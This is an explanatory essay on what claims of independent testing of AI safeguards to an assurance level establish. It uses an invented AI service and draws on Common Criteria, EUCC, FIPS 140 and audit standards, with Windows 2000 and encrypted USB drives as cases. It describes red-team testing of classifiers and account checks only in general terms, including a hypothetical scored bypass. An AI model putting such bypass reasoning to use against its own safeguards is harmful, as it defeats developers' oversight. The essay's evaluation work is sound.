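# What independent testing of AI safeguards to a stated assurance level can and cannot show

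## What a claim of independent testing consists of

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as classifiers that screen requests, identity checks, and staff who monitor the logs. Some hire outside specialists to attack the safeguards, then publish a sentence or two about the result. Buyers and regulators increasingly rely on those sentences, often without seeing the work behind them.

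Independent testing of AI safeguards to a stated assurance level borrows from computer security certification and auditing. In security certification, an international scheme called the Common Criteria grades evaluations of computer products on seven levels. In auditing, an outsider checks a company's statement on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves. Practitioners in both fields use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a system has the protective properties someone claims for it.

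### An invented service and its claim

The following service is invented. A developer offers a language model through an app and through an API, the interface by which customers' own software sends requests. Accounts come in three tiers. Anyone may open a public account. A verified account requires proof of identity. A vetted account goes to organisations whose work the developer has looked into, a vaccine laboratory for instance, and it unlocks help that the public tier refuses. Three safeguards surround the model: a screening classifier, which is a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks the forbidden ones; account checks, which settle who belongs in which tier; and log monitoring, in which staff and software search the records of past use for signs of abuse. On its website the developer states:

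> "An independent laboratory tested our safeguards for three weeks, with 2,000 prompts and 300 expert hours, and found no bypass."

The numbers make this claim more informative than a bare "independently tested", but a reader also needs to know what the laboratory examined, in which version, against what sort of attacker, with what access and effort, who did the work, what criterion they used to judge the outcome, and when. The claim omits most of these details, and for each one it omits, it could still be true if the answer were disappointing.

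### How the claim changes when a part is missing

The object of the test could be any of six combinations of two routes and three tiers. If the laboratory spread its work evenly, each combination got 50 hours and about 333 prompts. If it sent everything through the public tier of the app, the other five combinations went untested. Testers who only send prompts and read the answers also don't learn whether anyone at the company would have noticed them, so their work doesn't test log monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about the part examined as if it applied to the whole. For example, a developer may run a well-controlled flagship product alongside preview builds for partners and variants tuned for single customers. A good finding about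 the flagship would then be correct, but it would mislead anyone who took it as representative of the other versions.

The claim also needs to identify the version tested. Certifiers call the exact product, version and configuration they examined the "target of evaluation". *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (Persson, 2024) explains that, in Common Criteria work, a document called the security target fixes the scope, the configurations for which the result holds, and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. An AI service needs at least as much care. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same trained model can behave quite differently once the operator changes a filter threshold, gives the model a new tool, or routes some users' requests elsewhere. If the laboratory in the example tested a staging copy with a stricter filter, its result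 is about that copy.

The date matters for the same reason, but the claim gives only the duration, three weeks. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial information. Auditors who report on a process under it ordinarily limit their conclusion to the period they covered and don't conclude whether the process will keep working. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

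A simple calculation shows why the claim should specify the attacker. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on design principles for secure systems, Saltzer and Schroeder considered a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may well be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. Calling the password "strong" therefore means nothing without specifying the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. In the example, that could be an employee of a vetted organisation with a genuine account, and a buyer would learn little about that person from 300 hours of attacks by people posing as anonymous members of the public.

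The developer did report the testers' effort, but the figures are loose. Three hundred hours in three weeks is about two and a half people working full time. If those people wrote the 2,000 prompts themselves, they averaged one every nine minutes. If a script sent the prompts from a ready-made list in an afternoon, the hours went to other work that the claim doesn't describe. The developer also doesn't say what access the testers had. Even at the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors can query several versions of the model and switch the safety classifiers on and off. That access lets them work out whether the classifier stopped an attack or the model would have refused anyway, whereas testers with an ordinary customer account see only that the attack failed.

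On independence, the IAASB bars the auditor from being the party responsible for the thing under examination, the party that commissions the work or an intended user of the report, but it lets the company under examination hire the auditor. The ethics code behind its standard does treat contingent fees, financial interests, gifts and other services sold to the same client as bearing on independence. For the invented claim, control over publication may matter more than the fee. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually share non-public information with assessors under bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and developers can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have the chance to repair faults before an auditor publishes. "Found no bypass" might therefore describe the service on the last day of the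 third week, after two repairs. The repairs probably improved the service, but a reader would want to know about them.

The criterion is the easiest part to overlook because "bypass" seems not to need a definition. It could mean a single forbidden sentence, a complete and usable answer, or a universal bypass, which is one technique that defeats a safeguard across a whole class of forbidden requests. A laboratory that counts only universal bypasses could see forty individual failures and truthfully report no bypasses. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria "any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". In its example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and they reach different conclusions about the same customers.

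Auditors working to the standard have no choice about including most of these parts. Their report must identify the subject, the criteria, the level of assurance, the responsible party, the work done, any significant inherent limitations where appropriate, and the date. They may not report by a symbol alone, such as a badge on a website, unless a written report is readily available alongside it. With its gaps filled, the invented claim might run like this:

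> "From 2 to 20 March 2026, testers from Laboratory L spent 300 hours attacking the public tier with 2,000 handwritten prompts, through the app and the API, in the configuration then live. We paid them a fixed fee, and they were free to publish. They posed as anonymous members of the public, used ordinary accounts and knew nothing of the classifier's design. We agreed to count a technique as a bypass if it drew usable answers to at least half of a fixed set of forbidden questions. The testers found no bypass, and we made no repairs during the test. They did not examine the other tiers or the log monitoring."

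This sounds weaker than the original and could describe exactly the same work.

### Having a safeguard, its strength, and confidence in its strength

Readers of such claims tend to confuse three statements about a safeguard such as a screening classifier: that the service has it, that it is hard to bypass, and that there are good grounds for believing it is hard to bypass.

Anyone who can see how the service is built can check whether the classifier exists, but they learn very little from this about how much protection it provides. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many widely used systems of their day had features for preventing mistakes, often good enough that any breach was likely to be deliberate, and that it would still be wrong to consider those systems at all secure.

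A safeguard's strength is how well it holds up when someone tries to defeat it. Persson explains that Common Criteria evaluators divide strength into correctness and sufficiency. A control is correct if it does what its makers claim. The controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed. For example, an identity check that recognises every false document is correct, but it is insufficient against a person with a genuine passport and bad intentions. Testing the check with false documents would not reveal this, however many were used.

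Assurance is confidence in a safeguard's strength, and it depends on the examiner's work. An assurance level is a grade for how deeply someone examined a claim. *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), which sets the framework for European cybersecurity certificates, states that an assurance level indicates the level of the evaluation but "as such does not measure the security" of the product. Its preamble adds that information for consumers should stress that even a high level of certification is no guarantee. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal and replace the regulation.

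A weak system can therefore be examined very thoroughly. Suppose a laboratory spends six months with the classifier's code, the logs and accounts in every tier, and concludes that a competent amateur can get past the classifier in an hour. That is a high-assurance finding of low strength. A rival service might have an excellent classifier that nobody outside the company has examined, in which case strength is high and assurance is low. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that safeguards are very poor, but they mostly discuss favourable findings because in practice the company gets to fix problems before publication.

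A weak system can also earn a favourable result at a high assurance level if the promise being tested is modest enough. If the invented developer promised only that its account checks reject expired documents, an examiner could confirm that at any assurance level, and the service might still be easy to misuse.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors use standard terms for how much confidence their conclusions should give. The IAASB defines two grades, reasonable and limited assurance, by engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. An auditor giving limited assurance does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still add confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

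A reasonable assurance conclusion is worded as a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". In a limited assurance conclusion, the auditors cite "the procedures performed and evidence obtained" and then state that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity has failed to comply in some material respect. For the invented service, reasonable assurance would be an opinion that the safeguards met a stated criterion in March, while limited assurance would be a report that the auditors found nothing to make them think otherwise after doing a certain amount of work.

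The amount of work in a limited assurance engagement varies widely. The auditor may examine fewer items, and rely more on asking staff and less on testing whether controls operate. The resulting assurance can lie anywhere from just above trivial to just below reasonable, and the IAASB does not expect auditors to put a number on it. Readers can learn little from the conclusion without knowing the procedures, so the summary of work is ordinarily more detailed for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, and it must state that the assurance is substantially lower. Reasonable assurance is also less than absolute, because auditors test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

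A null result, a test that ended without finding a failure, does not by itself allow an auditor to give a limited assurance conclusion, even though "found no bypass" sounds like one. The auditor must also judge the evidence sufficient and appropriate. The IAASB expressly allows for the case in which nobody has noticed anything wrong but the evidence still cannot support a conclusion. If further work is impracticable in that case, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

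The standard also distinguishes assurance engagements from agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports factual findings without a conclusion. "We sent 2,000 prompts and none got through" is one such finding. The invented claim is closer to this than to either level of assurance. A security laboratory could in principle carry out an assurance engagement, because the IAASB allows practitioners who are not accountants if they meet ethics and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the accounting profession's own.

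### Access control and complete mediation

The account checks, one of the three safeguards in the example, need their own definition because much of the theory of security testing concerns mechanisms like them. They are access controls, which determine and enforce who may use which functions or data. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around what needs protecting, a door in the wall, and a guard at the door who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. The *access control* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers physical doors, including those of federal buildings.

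In the invented service, the account checks are the guard. They establish that a request comes from a vetted account and let it reach the functions of that account's tier. The classifier judges what a request contains, not who sent it. Log monitoring can reveal misuse only after it has happened. Saltzer and Schroeder compared that approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can still break in, but the owner will see the damage. They doubted that this works well for computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces.

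An access control is useful only if no request can get around it, a property called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "Every access to every object must be checked for authority", and they meant this to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the developer withdraws an organisation's vetted status on Monday, a server that still relies on Friday's check could still let that organisation in, so mediation is no longer complete.

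Complete mediation is therefore a claim about every route into the service, including routes the developer has forgotten. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative kind of requirement, which is hard to prove because the prover must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. A prompt typed into the app tests the safeguard on that route, but not access through a maintenance account left over from the service's launch.

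## How security certification schemes define depth

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense began sorting computer systems into classes under the Orange Book, a document nicknamed for the colour of its cover. The classes ran from D, which covered systems that met the requirements of no higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to make users log in individually and record what they did. A B1 system also attached labels such as "secret" to data and enforced rules about who could read what. An A1 system had much the same features as a B3 system, but its developer had to supply a formal, mathematical specification of the design and show that the system matched it.

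Each class specified both a system's features and the depth of its examination, though a buyer might want to choose these separately. A simple product could not earn a high class, however carefully evaluators had studied it. The Common Criteria, the later international scheme, separates the two choices. Developers select what the product should do from a catalogue of security functions, and how deeply a laboratory should examine it from a catalogue of assurance requirements.

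### From security target to certificate

An evaluation starts with the security target, which the developer normally writes. It lists the scope, assumptions, threats and objectives, along with the requirements derived from those objectives. For the account checks in the invented AI service, the threat might be that a member of the public reaches functions reserved for vetted organisations. The developer might also assume that the staff who approve those organisations are honest, in which case the evaluation would not cover a corrupt employee.

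Developers have good reasons to keep the target small. Persson calls the choice of scope a pragmatic decision, because the target has to include the security functions but evaluators must also be able to evaluate it, which can depend on whether source code is available. Any optional feature the developer includes has to be good enough to pass, and every extra platform or configuration means more testing.

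A developer can also build the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category of products, such as passports or payment terminals. Profiles are generally optional in the Common Criteria. They help buyers because the developers of two products that meet the same profile have at least committed to the same requirements.

The laboratory evaluates the security target first, because the rest of the evaluation relies on it. It then reviews extensive documentation, including design documents, user guides, test plans, and records such as visitor logs. Persson remarks that the assurance requirements take the time and effort in an evaluation, since nearly all of them call for documents that one person must write and another must check. Evaluators may also inspect the developer's offices. A sample checklist in Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, *Common Methodology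 for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), includes whether the fence is high enough and whether the emergency exit opens from outside. The evaluators also run tests, look for vulnerabilities, and set out their verdicts in a technical report.

A certifying body then reviews the laboratory's work. Under the manual, each national scheme decides how to conduct this review. For example, evaluators may present their findings to the certifiers, or the certifiers may redo the work. Each scheme also decides what happens when the laboratory finds a problem. Some may let the evaluation continue once the developer has repaired the product, while others may stop it and require the developer to resubmit the product. A certificate can therefore describe a product that failed at first, just as "found no bypass" can describe a service that was repaired twice.

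If the certifiers are satisfied, they issue the certificate and publish a report with it. In the EU's version of the scheme, the EUCC, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires both the laboratory and the certifying body to finish their work without objection before the certificate is issued. It also prohibits self-assessment and requires testing and certification to operate independently of each other.

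### The seven evaluation assurance levels

Developers can pick assurance requirements one at a time, but they usually choose a ready-made package called an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Common Criteria (2022) defines the current levels. The table shows what each level adds to the one below it.

| Level | Design evidence added | Functional testing added | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
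| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic specification of functions and interfaces | Laboratory tests the product against the specification | AVA_VAN.1 |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Basic design and a description of the security architecture | Developer supplies its own test results; laboratory confirms a sample and runs further tests | AVA_VAN.2 |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | Fuller specification and an architectural design | Analysis of how well the tests cover the specification; tests against the basic design | AVA_VAN.2, unchanged |
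| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete specification, modular design, and the implementation, such as source code | Nothing new | AVA_VAN.3 |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal specification and design; well-structured internals | Tests against the modular design | AVA_VAN.4 |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of selected security policies; mapping of the whole implementation; internals of minimal complexity | Rigorous analysis of coverage; tests in a justified order | AVA_VAN.5 |
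| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | Formal specification and formal high-level design | Tests against the implementation; laboratory confirms all the developer's results | AVA_VAN.5, unchanged |

A semi-formal document uses a restricted language with defined meanings. A formal one adds rules of inference, so evaluators can check a derivation as they would a proof. The table omits the requirements on guidance, delivery and development site security, some of which also become stricter at higher levels.

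A laboratory should be able to complete an evaluation at EAL1, the lowest level, without the developer's help and at minimal cost. The standard recommends EAL1 where threats are not considered serious. EAL2 requires the developer's cooperation. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line, because a developer who wants EAL5 has probably designed the product for it from the start. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that evaluators can analyse formally.

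The steps between levels are uneven. EAL4 adds source code to the material examined at EAL3 and assumes a stronger attacker, but it requires no additional functional testing. The vulnerability analysis is the same at EAL2 and EAL3, and again at EAL6 and EAL7. A buyer who mainly worries about attackers will learn more from the AVA_VAN level in the last column than from the EAL.

Developers can also strengthen a package by adding requirements or substituting harder ones, which is called augmentation. They cannot remove any, so an EAL4 evaluation always includes source code review. Sellers tend to write an augmented level with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", which doesn't identify the addition. The plus sign can mean very different things to a buyer, since the addition could be a procedure for handling reported flaws or AVA_VAN.5, the hardest vulnerability analysis in the catalogue.

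EALs mostly indicate how thoroughly a product has been examined. Persson points out that EAL1 to EAL4 impose no requirements on how the product is designed. But from EAL5 upwards the developer must build the product in a modular way, and at EAL6 its security functions must also be layered and simple, because evaluators cannot analyse an overly complex design as deeply as these levels require.

### Vulnerability analysis and attack potential

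Under AVA_VAN, evaluators look for possible weaknesses, judge whether an attacker of a given capability could exploit them, and try attacks to confirm that judgment. They are also supposed to consider undocumented interfaces, including forgotten support facilities like one that could let someone bypass the invented service's account checks. The five levels differ in how evaluators search for weaknesses and how capable an attacker they assume.

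| Level | How evaluators search | Attack potential the product must resist | A working attack fails the product if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Unstructured analysis, using the design documents | Basic | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis, following up areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis of all the design evidence, to a plan set beforehand | Moderate | 19 or less |
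| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical analysis, as at AVA_VAN.4 | High | 24 or less |

An area of concern is something that looks risky before anyone knows of an attack on it, such as an interface far more complicated than it needs to be.

The scores in the last column measure attack potential, roughly the effort and resources an attack requires. Evaluators add up points for five factors: the time it takes to find and carry out the attack, the attacker's general expertise, knowledge of the product, the window of opportunity, and the equipment. The window of opportunity covers how much access the attacker needs, whether anyone would notice, and, for a physical device, how many samples the attacker would use up.

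Suppose that a tester working on the invented AI service manages to reach the vetted tier's functions from a public account. The attack took one expert six weeks. She used an ordinary computer and documentation that the developer shares with partners under a confidentiality agreement. She also needed access to the service for two weeks, during which the people monitoring the logs might have caught her. The official table gives this score:

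| Factor | Points available | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | More than one month, up to two | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: access for less than a month | 4 |
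| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several bespoke types) | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

Twenty points is the bottom of the High band, so the account checks would fail at AVA_VAN.5 but could pass at AVA_VAN.4, even though the attack works and the evaluators know about it. They would record a residual vulnerability, which is a known weakness that is too hard for the assumed attacker to exploit.

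The verdict depends heavily on individual judgements. If nobody were watching the logs, the evaluators might award no points for the window of opportunity, and the product would fail at AVA_VAN.4 with a total of 16. If the partner documentation had leaked, the total would be 17 and the product would also fail. The Common Criteria methodology describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose intermediate values or adjust the table to the technology. It also warns that several weaknesses that each score well can combine to make a product easier to attack.

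A worked example in the manual shows how easy it can be to attack a control that seems sensible. Users of a network choose a password of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case, a user chooses only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock, and will need 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. A layman can do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge. The manual scores the attack at 1, so the control would fail at every AVA_VAN level even if the lock worked as its developer described.

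Evaluators may not find the more difficult attacks. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation would not consider attacks needing Moderate potential or more. Evaluators at that level have to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next band up, Enhanced-Basic. A reader can therefore learn very little from an AVA_VAN.2 report with no residual vulnerabilities about what a determined expert could do in two months.

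The general table also combines the effort needed to discover an attack with the effort needed to use it. Smart card evaluators score the two separately, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), whose slides compare the two methods. The distinction matters for anything connected to the internet, where one person may discover an attack and thousands may copy it. The slides describe the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic" and multi-part attacks as "not really considered", and they list how to evaluate software alone as an issue. GlobalPlatform is an industry body for secure chips and devices, so these doubts come from people who use the scores in their work.

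### "Substantial" and "high" in the European scheme

EU law sets three assurance levels for cybersecurity certificates: basic, substantial and high. The EUCC offers only the upper two and assigns them solely by the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). AVA_VAN.1 and 2 count as "substantial", and AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 count as "high". An EAL3 product without augmentation would therefore be "substantial" and an EAL4 product "high".

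This makes "high" a wide category. An attack that scores 14 points disqualifies a product at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.3, yet both levels are certified as "high". The European Commission requires a product's label to show the AVA_VAN level next to the assurance level, so a buyer who knows the scale can tell the two apart from the label, but not from a sales brochure that only uses the word "high".

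Under the EUCC, certifying bodies can normally issue certificates at the top two levels, AVA_VAN.4 and 5, only in two technical domains, smart cards and hardware with a protective casing, or under protection profiles that the Commission has listed. For these products, specialists have already agreed on which attacks to try and how to score them. For other products, the national authority must approve the evaluation method as an exception. It must also authorise any laboratory or certifying body that works at the "high" assurance level, after interviews and a review of at least one pilot case. The scheme covers products, so a hosted AI service would probably fall outside it.

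### Why the United States turned to protection profiles

The US scheme, which the National Security Agency runs through the National Information Assurance Partnership, has moved from EALs to protection profiles. The main argument for the change is that EAL results are hard to compare, because each developer can write its own security target and each laboratory decides how to investigate it. Two firewalls could both hold EAL4 even if only one developer had included remote administration in the target. Higher levels also take time and money, much of it spent on documents that buyers never see.

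In the profile approach, a profile defines the security functions for a product category and specific checks for each one, so different laboratories should get the same answer. ISO/IEC (2022), a technical report on the revised standards, distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation, and the profile approach is closer to specification-based evaluation.

US evaluations typically require "exact conformance" to the profile, which means a developer cannot claim more than the profile covers. The Common Criteria rules also prohibit augmenting an EAL under exact conformance. Buyers get comparable results, but the laboratory has less freedom to pursue an attack that the people who wrote the profile didn't think of. Whether this trade-off is good depends on how well they understood the product category, and they probably understood a mature one such as firewalls well.

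Developers who claim exact conformance also have longer to move to the 2022 text. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by atsec, the evaluation company where Persson works, they can start new evaluations under the previous version until the end of 2026, while schemes stopped accepting other new evaluations under it after June 2024. Two current certificates may therefore rest on different editions of the standard.

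### Grading features, and capping the time

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys), partly follows the Orange Book's approach. Its four levels specify features as well as scrutiny. At level 2, a hardware module must show signs of tampering, such as a broken seal, and at level 3 it must erase its keys when someone opens it. Level 4 also requires protection against extreme temperatures and voltages. From level 3, the developer must test individual components as well as the whole module.

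A higher FIPS level means more protection, at least against the attacks that its features address, whereas a higher EAL means a deeper examination of whatever the developer promised. FIPS Level 1 may be adequate for software on a server in a guarded building. An AI developer who advertises "FIPS-validated encryption" can be telling the truth, but NIST's validation covers only the encryption module, not the screening classifier.

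Fixed-time evaluation defines depth by how much time evaluators have. France's CSPN and Germany's BSZ, two national schemes for faster certification, set the number of working days in advance. In that time, evaluators check that the product does what its security target describes and then attack it. The European standard for this approach is EN 17640. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a bookseller's summary of the standard, mentions defined skill levels for evaluators, estimates of the work each task takes, and a way to calculate attack potential.

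With a fixed-time evaluation, a developer knows the price and finishing date and needs to produce far less paperwork than for a high EAL. But the same number of days allows a much deeper examination of a small product than of a large one. Evaluators might study every interface of a simple network filter in a few weeks, yet barely get through the configuration options of a product ten times the size in the same time. Schemes can limit this problem by accepting only products that can be evaluated in the time available or by allowing extra days.

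Fixed-time evaluation is the design that most resembles the invented developer's "three weeks, with 2,000 prompts and 300 expert hours". But a CSPN or BSZ evaluator follows a published method and tests against a written target, and a government agency reviews the result. The invented laboratory had a similar kind of budget but, as far as a reader can tell, no published method, written target or government review.

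### What each certificate asserts

In plain language, the issuers of these certificates assert the following.

| Certificate | What the issuer asserts |
|---|---|
| Common Criteria at an EAL | A laboratory did the work that the EAL prescribes on this version, in these configurations. The product met the requirements in its security target. The laboratory found no weakness that an attacker of the stated potential could exploit, provided the assumptions hold. |
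| EUCC, "substantial" or "high" | The same as above, for the stated assurance requirements, with vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 for "substantial" and at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 for "high". |
| Common Criteria under the US scheme | The product met the named protection profile and passed the checks prescribed for it. |
| FIPS 140-3 | This version of the module met the requirements for the stated level when run in its approved mode. |
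| CSPN or BSZ | Within a fixed budget, evaluators confirmed that the security functions worked as described and found no way to defeat them that would rule out a certificate. |

A Common Criteria certificate contains two claims. The first is that the product met its requirements, a positive conclusion of the kind auditors give with reasonable assurance. The second is that the laboratory found no exploitable weakness. This is a null result, but it comes from testing with a stated method and against a stated attacker.

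An EUCC certification report must include much of the information that the invented developer left out. As amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the scheme requires the certifying body to identify each component and its version number, the configuration that the laboratory tested, the assumptions about use, and the completion date. The report must also describe the developer's and evaluators' testing, including its depth, and any threat that the product does not counter if a buyer would need to know about it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the report and the security target, from which the developer may remove proprietary detail but nothing that a reader needs to understand the scope.

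### When the product changes or attacks improve

A developer with an EUCC certificate promises that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. Certificates last up to five years, or longer with the national authority's approval, and software rarely stays the same for long, so the scheme needs a way to deal with changes.

The developer first sends the certifying body an impact analysis, which describes the change and its effect on the evidence. The certifying body then decides whether the change is minor or major. The European Commission defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a series of minor changes can add up to a major one. For a minor change, the certifying body adds a maintenance report and the existing certificate stands. For a major change, the laboratory re-evaluates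 the product, reusing whatever earlier results still apply.

Repairing an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change. Taken strictly, this would force customers to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate. The scheme eases this problem by letting developers have their patching process evaluated in advance. A developer with an approved process can release a patch for a critical vulnerability immediately, but must send it to the laboratory within five working days.

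The procedure suits products that change a few times a year. An AI developer who adjusts a classifier's threshold every week would need to submit an impact analysis each time, and it isn't clear what the analysis would contain. A smart card developer can often show that a change leaves the access control code untouched, but an AI developer who has retrained a classifier would struggle to show that it still blocks everything it blocked before without repeating the tests.

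Attacks can also become easier while the product stays the same. Suppose somebody publishes the hypothetical 20-point attack together with a program that carries it out. A layman could then repeat it in an afternoon with an ordinary computer, public information and brief access to the service. The score would drop from 20 to 1, and a weakness that was acceptable at AVA_VAN.4 would now make the product fail at every level.

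EUCC certificate holders must watch for news of vulnerabilities in their certified products and analyse the impact, recalculating the attack potential where applicable. If the attack is still beyond the assumed attacker's capability, the vulnerability remains residual and the holder keeps monitoring it. Otherwise, the holder must propose a fix, and the certifying body reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certifying body withdraws the certificate.

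A holder can also ask for a re-assessment of an unchanged product against current attacks. The original laboratory repeats the parts of its work that new threats may have affected, especially the vulnerability analysis. The certifying body can then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate, or replace it with one of different scope. The scheme sets no fixed interval for re-assessment during the life of a certificate, so a product in its fourth year may have a vulnerability analysis that is four years old. National authorities must sample at least 4% of certificates every year for additional review.

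The certifying body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder deals with a problem, and can extend the suspension to a maximum of one year. The holder must tell buyers and stop promoting the product as certified, although under the European Commission rules the suspended certificate remains valid.

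## What later happened to certified products

Researchers have found serious flaws in products certified under both the Common Criteria and FIPS 140. How much a flaw counts against certification depends on why the evaluation did not find it. The flaw may have been in a part or use of the product that the target of evaluation left out. The evaluators may have covered the flawed part but only had to consider easier attacks or read some of the code. Or they may have missed something that their required work should have exposed.

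A flaw found later in a certified product is the laboratory's failure only if the evaluators should have caught it. A flaw that was outside the scope of the evaluation, or that only deeper testing would have found, doesn't contradict the certificate, although that won't comfort a customer who bought the product because it was certified.

### Windows 2000 and its assumed users

Microsoft got an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 on 25 October 2002 and publicised it heavily. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria*, the certificate applied to the system with Service Pack 3 and one more patch, installed on listed Compaq and Dell computers and configured as Microsoft's guides specified. The evaluators did not examine e-mail services, web applications, firewall functions or Terminal Services, which lets people use a computer remotely. They also assumed that the same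 administrators controlled all of any network the computer joined.

The requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the National Security Agency issued in 1999. It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News*, a blog post about later Windows versions evaluated against the same profile, notes that the profile also assumes that the computers are in premises that keep intruders out and that the people managing them are competent.

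In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, summarized the result for ordinary buyers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". His main complaint was that an assurance level means nothing without the requirements behind it. He wrote that a program that very reliably paints the screen red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to a customer who needs a black screen. Shapiro thought the Windows requirements were so weak that a deeper evaluation would have been pointless. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better.

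Shapiro also claimed that an EAL4 evaluation amounts to checking paperwork and that "essentially none of the code is inspected". Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, showed that this was wrong. The evaluation manual at the time required laboratories to examine a sample of the code, and to keep sampling if the first sample raised concerns. They also had to assess the design and visit the development site. Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements could not protect a computer connected to the internet, but questioned whether anyone had claimed they could. The profile was derived from the Orange Book's C2 class, which dated from 1985.

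Both were partly right. Jarvis was correct about the rules, but a sample leaves much of the code unread in a system that, by an estimate he cites, had 60 million lines. The vulnerability analysis only had to show that the system resisted attackers with low attack potential. The evaluation might therefore not have gone deep enough to find a coding error in an unsampled part of the login system. An attack by e-mail would have been outside its scope. The laboratory would have been at fault if it had missed, say, a simple way for one ordinary user to read another's protected files.

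The evaluators can fairly reply that nobody claimed more for Windows 2000, but that doesn't help buyers much. The certificate gave almost no relevant assurance to a company that wanted to put its web server online. Redmond Channel Partner suggested calling the system "securable" instead of secure, since a buyer still had to configure, patch and protect it. The profile's wording didn't make its limits obvious either. It described an environment with a "moderate level of risk", which *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) called grade inflation. Shapiro thought people in the Common Criteria community exaggerated the levels slightly because they worried that assurance would seem impossibly difficult.

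### The encrypted USB drives

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read encrypted USB drives without the password. IEEE Spectrum's list of affected products includes SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston drives that were certified at Level 2 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3.

SySS did not break the drives' encryption, which used AES, a standard algorithm, with a 256-bit key. Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) explains that the problem was in the program on the user's computer that checked the password. After accepting a password, the program sent the drive a message to unlock the data, and that message didn't depend on the password. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, quotes an account saying that the message was the same for every drive of this type. Anyone who could get the program to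 send it could read the files. Deeg, Eichelmann and Schreiber (2011), in *Programmed Insecurity*, a later SySS paper on another drive, wrote that this had taken "just a few mouse clicks".

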